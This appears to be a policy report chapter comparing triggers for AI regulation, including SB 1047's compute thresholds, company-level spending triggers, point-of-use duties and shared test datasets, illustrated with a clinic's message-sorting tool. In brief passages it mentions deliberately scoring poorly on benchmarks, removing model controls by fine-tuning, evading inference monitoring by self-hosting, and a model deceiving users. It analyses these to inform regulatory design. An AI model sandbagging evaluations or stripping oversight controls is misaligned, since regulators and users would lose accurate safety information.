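California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered many changes that involve no training. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the June 2024 version defined a "post-training modification" as a change to a covered model's capabilities "by any means". The definition's examples included fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software.

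The bill called the modified model a "covered model derivative" and left most of the duties with the company that had trained the original. It would have required that company, before using or releasing a model or a derivative, to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties, and to put reasonable safeguards in place. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become a developer itself, with its own duties.

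SB 1047 would have closed the gap that California's current law leaves when a company fine-tunes another developer's frontier model. It would have kept the original developer responsible for the modified model. That developer would have had to anticipate what other companies might do with the model, which is especially hard if anyone can download it.

The penalties were also much larger than under SB 53, where the maximum is $1 million. A first violation could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on the model, excluding labour, and later ones up to 30%. For a model that cost $100 million excluding labour, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

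However, the wide definition applied only to models that were already covered, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A developer could have given tools to a smaller model, or combined hundreds of smaller models into one system, without creating a covered model. Falling prices would have exempted more models. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million one year and cloud computing became 10% cheaper the next, an identical training run would cost $90 million and fall outside the law.

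An earlier version of the bill came closer to a behavioural trigger, because it also covered any model that "can reasonably be expected to have similar performance capabilities" on common benchmarks, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*. That wording could have covered an efficient model trained with much less compute. But developers would have had to predict a model's scores, and they would have had a reason to choose benchmarks on which it scored poorly or to make it score poorly on purpose. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, as the best models all approach full marks.

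### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying frontier AI laws to large developers as companies, instead of to particular models. In their sample text, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and take no position on what duties covered companies should have.

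A trigger based on annual spending gives a covered company no regulatory reason to choose one design over another. A developer that spends $3 billion a year stays covered even if it trains a smaller model or replaces pretraining with reinforcement learning. This works only if the duties apply to everything the company does. If the law required a separate report for each large model, companies would again have a reason to choose designs that avoid review.

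They argue that this approach also matches how risk arises. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method that a developer failed to protect, or a developer might run a group of small models that are dangerous only in combination. A rule about individual models would miss both. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, rather than to drug makers, whose products do not usually become more dangerous after leaving the factory.

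The new way to avoid review is to stay below the spending limit. A company could split its research between two affiliates that each spend $600 million, or record some research spending as product development. Lawmakers can limit the first tactic by requiring related companies' spending to be counted together. Under SB 1047, courts were to disregard corporate structures that developers had set up to avoid liability unreasonably.

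Genuinely small companies are a harder problem. As training becomes more efficient, a company that spends $300 million may be able to build a model that would have cost $1 billion a few years earlier. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider exempting small companies an advantage because it protects startups and lets regulators concentrate on a few developers, but this holds only while the greatest risks come from the companies that spend the most. The Center for Data Innovation instead wants a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which would cover a small company with a dangerous model but would again discourage developers from testing.

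Another criticism concerns the duties a law imposes rather than what triggers them. California's SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no US law or proposal requires those practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The paper is not replying to Ball and Ramakrishnan, but its criticism applies to any company-level law that only requires a company to follow its own plan. A developer under such a law has little reason to redesign a product, because it can rewrite the plan instead.

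An industry body with binding rules could set stricter duties than a legislature and update them more often. The US executive branch is considering creating one, according to a 2026 article in Lawfare. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body, or that its rules would stifle development. Members would also have a stake in how the body defined a frontier developer, since a narrow definition would exempt some of them and a wide one would burden their smaller rivals.

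California has not settled these questions either. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies the law should cover among the state's remaining decisions.

A company-level law would not cover the clinic's message-sorting tool. The clinic spends far less than $1 billion, and Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude narrow systems that perform specific tasks.

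### Duties at the point of use

A law that regulates how software is used comes closest to treating different designs equally. If such a law covered any software that decides which patients a nurse sees first, a clinic would have the same duties whether it trained a model, prompted one or wrote a list of phrases that signal danger.

Texas considered a law of this type, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to prepare risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs or to services such as banking and health care. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that the bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, and by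 their own account the bill exempted small businesses that used AI, but the objection still applies to larger employers.

A narrower definition that counted only final decisions would be easy to get around. A bank could have a model recommend which loans to refuse and a member of staff click to confirm each refusal. Legislators have to choose between covering many harmless uses and leaving this gap open.

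A model's users also know less about it than its developer does. A clinic can measure how often its tool misses chest pain, but it has little chance of finding out whether the underlying model would deceive its users. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such risks arise in training, so the developer has to deal with them.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examines a different kind of duty at this stage, which would fall mainly on companies that run models for customers. Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the computation a model uses to answer requests, such as requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and checking a model's written reasoning. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use.

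Those ratings measure whether the technology exists, not whether it would withstand attempts to defeat it. Ansari finds none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, though controls run by a cloud platform may survive. The simplest way to avoid these duties would be to download a model and run it on one's own computers. Checking individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking a training run does, which would be a serious drawback for a tool that reads patients' messages.

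### Making revalidation cheaper

Regulators could also keep the law's coverage the same and reduce the cost of reviewing the designs it already covers. They could do this with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which authorise changes in advance, or with automated tests on a shared set of cases.

In the earlier worked example, fine-tuning was worth $360,000 a year more than prompting before subtracting the cost of six reviews and $60,000 of delay. If a shared test cut the price of a review from $150,000 to $40,000, the six reviews would cost $240,000, and fine-tuning would be worth $60,000 more than prompting after both costs. The developer would switch to fine-tuning at any review price below $50,000, even though the law would still not cover the prompted model. Teams that prefer prompting for other reasons would keep using it.

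China has begun to build shared test datasets. According to Liu and Yu, an independent laboratory runs the test on an "assessment dataset" that the manufacturer never sees. Using one is optional but counts in the manufacturer's favour. The 2019 review points required the dataset to be much larger than the sample used in any single test, and each test to use a new random sample. The organisers had to replace some of the cases regularly and could publish the old ones.

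Sharing a set of labelled messages spreads its cost across developers. Suppose three doctors each label the same 5,000 messages, at a minute per message. That is 250 hours of work, or $50,000 at $200 an hour. If 20 developers split the bill, each pays $2,500. Someone has to pay for the first set before any developer has signed up, so a government or industry association may need to start the project.

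Secrecy doesn't fully protect the test, because a developer can learn from the scores. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of its tool, all with a true accuracy of 88%, and the laboratory tests each one on 500 messages. The best would typically score nearly 91% by luck alone. The laboratory could limit the number of attempts, or retest the winner on new messages before accepting the result.

A shared test may also fit a clinic poorly. A tool that does well on messages from large city hospitals might miss urgent messages from patients who write in a regional dialect or mix two languages. Developers who focus on the shared test could neglect these patients. The clinic would still need a smaller test of its own, which would reduce the saving.

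### Which triggers regulators can check

Each option puts the cost on different people and requires a different measurement.

| Option | Who bears most of the cost | What the regulator must be able to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Review after a significant change in performance | The manufacturer, which tests every update | Whether the test was large enough and resembled real use |
| Duties for modified versions of large models | The original developer | The original model's compute and cost, and what others have added to it |
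| Duties for large companies | The biggest developers | AI research spending across related companies |
| Duties at the point of use | Businesses that use AI, and cloud companies | What the software decides and how people act on it |
| Cheaper tests under existing law | Whoever funds the shared cases | Whether a score on those cases predicts performance elsewhere |

Defenders of design-based triggers argue that design measurements are easier to check and harder to dispute than tests of behaviour. A company can argue for months about whether a test was fair. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes compute as relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify. Compute also depends on physical resources, including data centres, which are difficult to hide. Caputo notes that regulators could track the companies that were scaling up pretraining by following the chips and energy they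 used.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that compute is becoming harder to define. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does every answer it gives count as training? Two states could answer differently, so a model could be covered in one and not the other. Spending has similar problems, but companies already keep accounts, and auditors have long experience checking them.

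For small products such as the message-sorting tool, a simple design trigger is easy to check. Software can calculate a short digital fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. An inspector could compare fingerprints to see whether a model's parameters had changed since the last review. The same method works for prompts and stored documents, so a rule could cover all three. It doesn't work for a vendor's model, whose files the clinic can't see.

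A rule could combine the two approaches by using the fingerprint to decide when to run a cheap automated test, and the test's result to decide whether the product needs an expensive review. The clinic would also run the test on a fixed schedule, in case the vendor had changed its model. Prompting and fine-tuning would then both trigger the same test, and the inspector could confirm that the clinic had run it.

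Tests sometimes give false alarms. At the usual significance threshold, about one harmless change in 20 would appear to alter performance. A clinic that made 100 harmless changes to its prompts and documents in a year could expect five unnecessary reviews, which would cost $750,000 at the price in the worked example. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more harmful changes. The clinic could repeat the test on new messages before paying for a review, but doctors would have to label those messages first.
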